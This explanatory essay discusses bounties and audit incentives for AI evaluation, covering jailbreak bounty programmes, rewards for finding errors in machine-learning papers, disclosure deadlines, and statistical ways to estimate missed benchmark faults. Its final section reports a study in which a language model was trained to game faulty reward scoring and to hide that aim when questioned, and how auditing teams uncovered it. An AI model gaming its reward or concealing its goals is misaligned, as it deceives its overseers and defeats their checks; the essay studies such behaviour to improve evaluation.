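AI companies already run bounties, mostly for narrow kinds of failure. In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards that works on many forbidden questions. The bounty focused on questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The same year OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to make its ChatGPT agent answer ten dangerous biology questions with a single universal jailbreak. In October 2025 Google started a separate bounty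 programme for its AI products, with rewards of up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses. It covered security problems, such as an attacker making an AI assistant act against its user, but excluded jailbreaks.

None of these three programmes paid people to find an error in a published benchmark score, or to show that a safety report had overstated its evidence. Someone who discovered that a developer had chosen a misleading test would probably have had to publish the finding without being paid.

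A prize that goes only to the first team to succeed can also be a weak incentive. If 50 equally skilled teams compete for $25,000 and one succeeds, the average team earns $500, about two days' pay at the postdoctoral salary Wessel mentioned. Paying several teams for different successful methods would give each team a better chance of earning something and help the developer find more than one weakness in its safeguards.

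The companies that offer these bounties also decide who earns them. Wang and colleagues explain that in Google's older security programmes, the published tables give only the maximum for each kind of bug. Google's reviewers set the actual payment, adjusting it for the quality of the report and how easily an attacker could use the flaw. Bug hunters can choose between programmes, so a company that underpays them may lose them to a competitor. But an evaluator who reports that a model is unsafe to release may be asking for a delay that would cost the developer far more than any bounty, so the developer is a poor judge of that claim.

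Rege proposes that independent panels reward people who find errors in machine-learning papers. The panels would award about $5,000 for showing that test questions were in the training data, $15,000 for a failed replication of the central claim, and $50,000 for showing that a baseline, the rival result a new method claims to beat, was fabricated or impossibly strong. He expects many checks to have a clear answer. One such check, rerunning an experiment with different random numbers, might take about five days on one graphics processor.

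Unlike ERROR, such a programme would not need the authors' consent, because many machine-learning researchers post their code and models online. But Rege recognises that bounty hunters would concentrate on the papers that are easiest to check. Authors who share everything would face more accusations than those who share nothing. A programme could avoid penalising openness by requiring everyone it covers to give checkers access, or by paying a bounty to anyone who shows that a paper cannot be checked because its code is missing.

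Tests of a model's behaviour need a further rule, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, someone who asks 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. A bounty for any single dangerous answer would mostly reward people for asking many times, and AI critics could submit such answers in large numbers. A deposit would not discourage these submissions, because each answer would be genuine.

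The arbiter needs a numerical claim. Suppose a developer states that its model gives a dangerous answer to a certain kind of question less than once in 10,000 attempts. A checker could announce in advance that she will make exactly 10,000 attempts. If she gets five dangerous answers, she has strong evidence against the claim, because a model at the stated limit would produce five or more in only about one in 270 such tests.

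Developers seldom make claims this precise. Brundage and colleagues say this is partly why outside groups mostly measure what models can do and rarely verify a company's specific statements. A regulator or a large customer could require developers to state their failure rates, and a bounty could then reward anyone who proved a statement wrong.

Bounties for dangerous failures also create a security problem. Every successful entrant knows how to get forbidden information, and a criminal might pay more for that method than the developer would. OpenAI required entrants in its biology challenge to sign a confidentiality agreement, which reduces the risk of publication but prevents outsiders from judging whether the company fixed the fault. An arbiter with access to the evidence could publicly confirm the fix without describing the method.

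### A date the developer cannot move

Confirming a failure does little for the public if the developer can delay the report until the model is obsolete. Illinois requires developers to publish a high-level summary of each audit within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

The developer could still delay bad news by arguing over a draft for months before accepting a final report, or dilute it with a high-level summary that omits the most embarrassing details. A contract could instead set the publication deadline from the day the auditor first reports a finding, as security researchers often do with their 90-day deadlines. It could also let the auditor write the summary. The developer would have time to correct factual mistakes and publish a reply, but could not delay publication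 by refusing to agree.

Some details should stay secret for longer, including instructions that would help someone make a weapon or steal a model. Evaluators can report that a failure exists, how serious it is and whether the developer has fixed it, without explaining how to reproduce it. Brundage and colleagues describe a precedent in which METR read an unredacted version of a company's safety document and then said publicly whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. This gave readers an outside opinion on the redactions without revealing the hidden passages.

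More evaluators also means more people who could leak confidential information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only certain staff may see. The rules cover accidental disclosure in conversation as well as access to computer systems. Developers can also require evaluators to work on their premises. These precautions take time and money, and small groups will find them hardest to manage, so strict security rules could reduce the already small number of evaluators.

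Confidentiality can also protect the evaluator's relationship with the developer. METR's policy assigns confidentiality levels to information about its funding and its relationships with companies, as well as to the companies' technical secrets. Keeping a model's design secret has a security purpose, but it is much harder to see one for hiding who paid for an evaluation or whether the developer could veto its publication. A central pool could make those terms public for every audit it funds.

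### How many faults remain?

Organisers can estimate how many faults evaluators have missed in a benchmark by planting some of their own. Suppose they secretly add 20 faults to a benchmark of several hundred questions, for instance by changing correct answers or loosening tests. Evaluators find 12 of the 20 planted faults, or 60%, along with 9 real ones. If they were equally good at finding real faults, those 9 are 60% of all the real faults, so there were about 15 and about 6 remain.

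Chance alone makes this estimate rough. If evaluators find 12 of 20 planted faults, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%. The 9 real faults they found would then imply a total of between 11 and 25, with 2 to 16 still hidden. Planting 100 faults would narrow the range, but the organisers would have to invent many more faults and the evaluators would have far more to read.

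The more serious weakness is the assumption that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. The table holds the number of real finds at 9 and varies only the evaluators' true chance of finding a real fault.

| Chance of finding each real fault | Real faults in total | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 60% | 15 | 6 |
| 30% | 30 | 21 |
| 15% | 60 | 51 |

Planted faults are often too easy to find. An organiser may change a number that any careful reader would question, whereas the benchmark's creators and earlier users have already missed the real faults. The estimate would then be 6 hidden faults when there might be 21 or more. Planted faults can also be too hard to find. A test built from the deliberately subtle bugs that OpenAI planted to train CriticGPT would underestimate how well a critic finds ordinary bugs, and so overestimate how many remain.

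These evaluators may be unable to find some real faults. For example, nobody can tell from the questions and marking scheme alone whether a model has memorised some of the questions. Even if evaluators found every planted wrong answer, the estimate would not cover memorisation. Organisers would need to plant each kind of fault separately, and they cannot plant a kind that nobody has thought of.

Evaluators can also estimate how many faults remain without planting any, by comparing what two teams find. Suppose one team finds 10 real faults and another finds 9, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found 6 of the first team's 10, or 60%. If its 9 faults are also 60% of the total, there are about 15 faults. Together the teams found 13, which leaves about 2. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to notice the same conspicuous faults. Two teams that each found the same 9 would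 appear to have found everything, even if both had missed 50 others. Using teams with different training, or AI critics from different companies, would make the estimate more reliable.

### A model with a hidden objective

Anthropic tried something similar with a whole model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a secret aim, then asked teams to discover it.

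The secret aim was to get high scores from the program that rated the model's answers during training, even where the scoring was faulty. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents that described supposed flaws in such programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws, and it also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents. They also trained it not to reveal its aim when asked.

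Four teams investigated the model, and three discovered the aim. These three could examine the model's internal workings and its training data. They questioned the model, searched the data and used tools for finding recognisable concepts in the model's internal calculations. The fourth team, which failed, could only question the model and read its replies.

The exercise showed that people can sometimes find a deliberately hidden aim in a model. With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The aim may also have been easier to find than one that arose by accident, because a team could search the training data for the invented documents. A model that developed a bad aim unintentionally might have no such evidence in its training data.

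All four teams examined the same altered model, so nobody learned how often they would have reported a fault in an unaltered one. They also knew they were in an auditing exercise and had good reason to expect a fault. Radiologists behaved differently when half their cases had cancer than when almost none did, and AI evaluators' behavior may also depend on how common faults are. A fuller trial would give each team several models, only some of them altered, and record the false alarms.

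The researchers also did not test whether a reward for finding the aim would have made the teams search harder. The fourth team's failure suggests that a reward might not have helped it much. One team is too few to show whether limited access or lack of skill caused the failure, but most outside evaluators have similarly limited access. Brundage and colleagues report that these evaluators can usually only send a model questions and read its replies. A developer could offer them a large bounty at little risk to itself if the evidence they needed was in training data they were not allowed to see.
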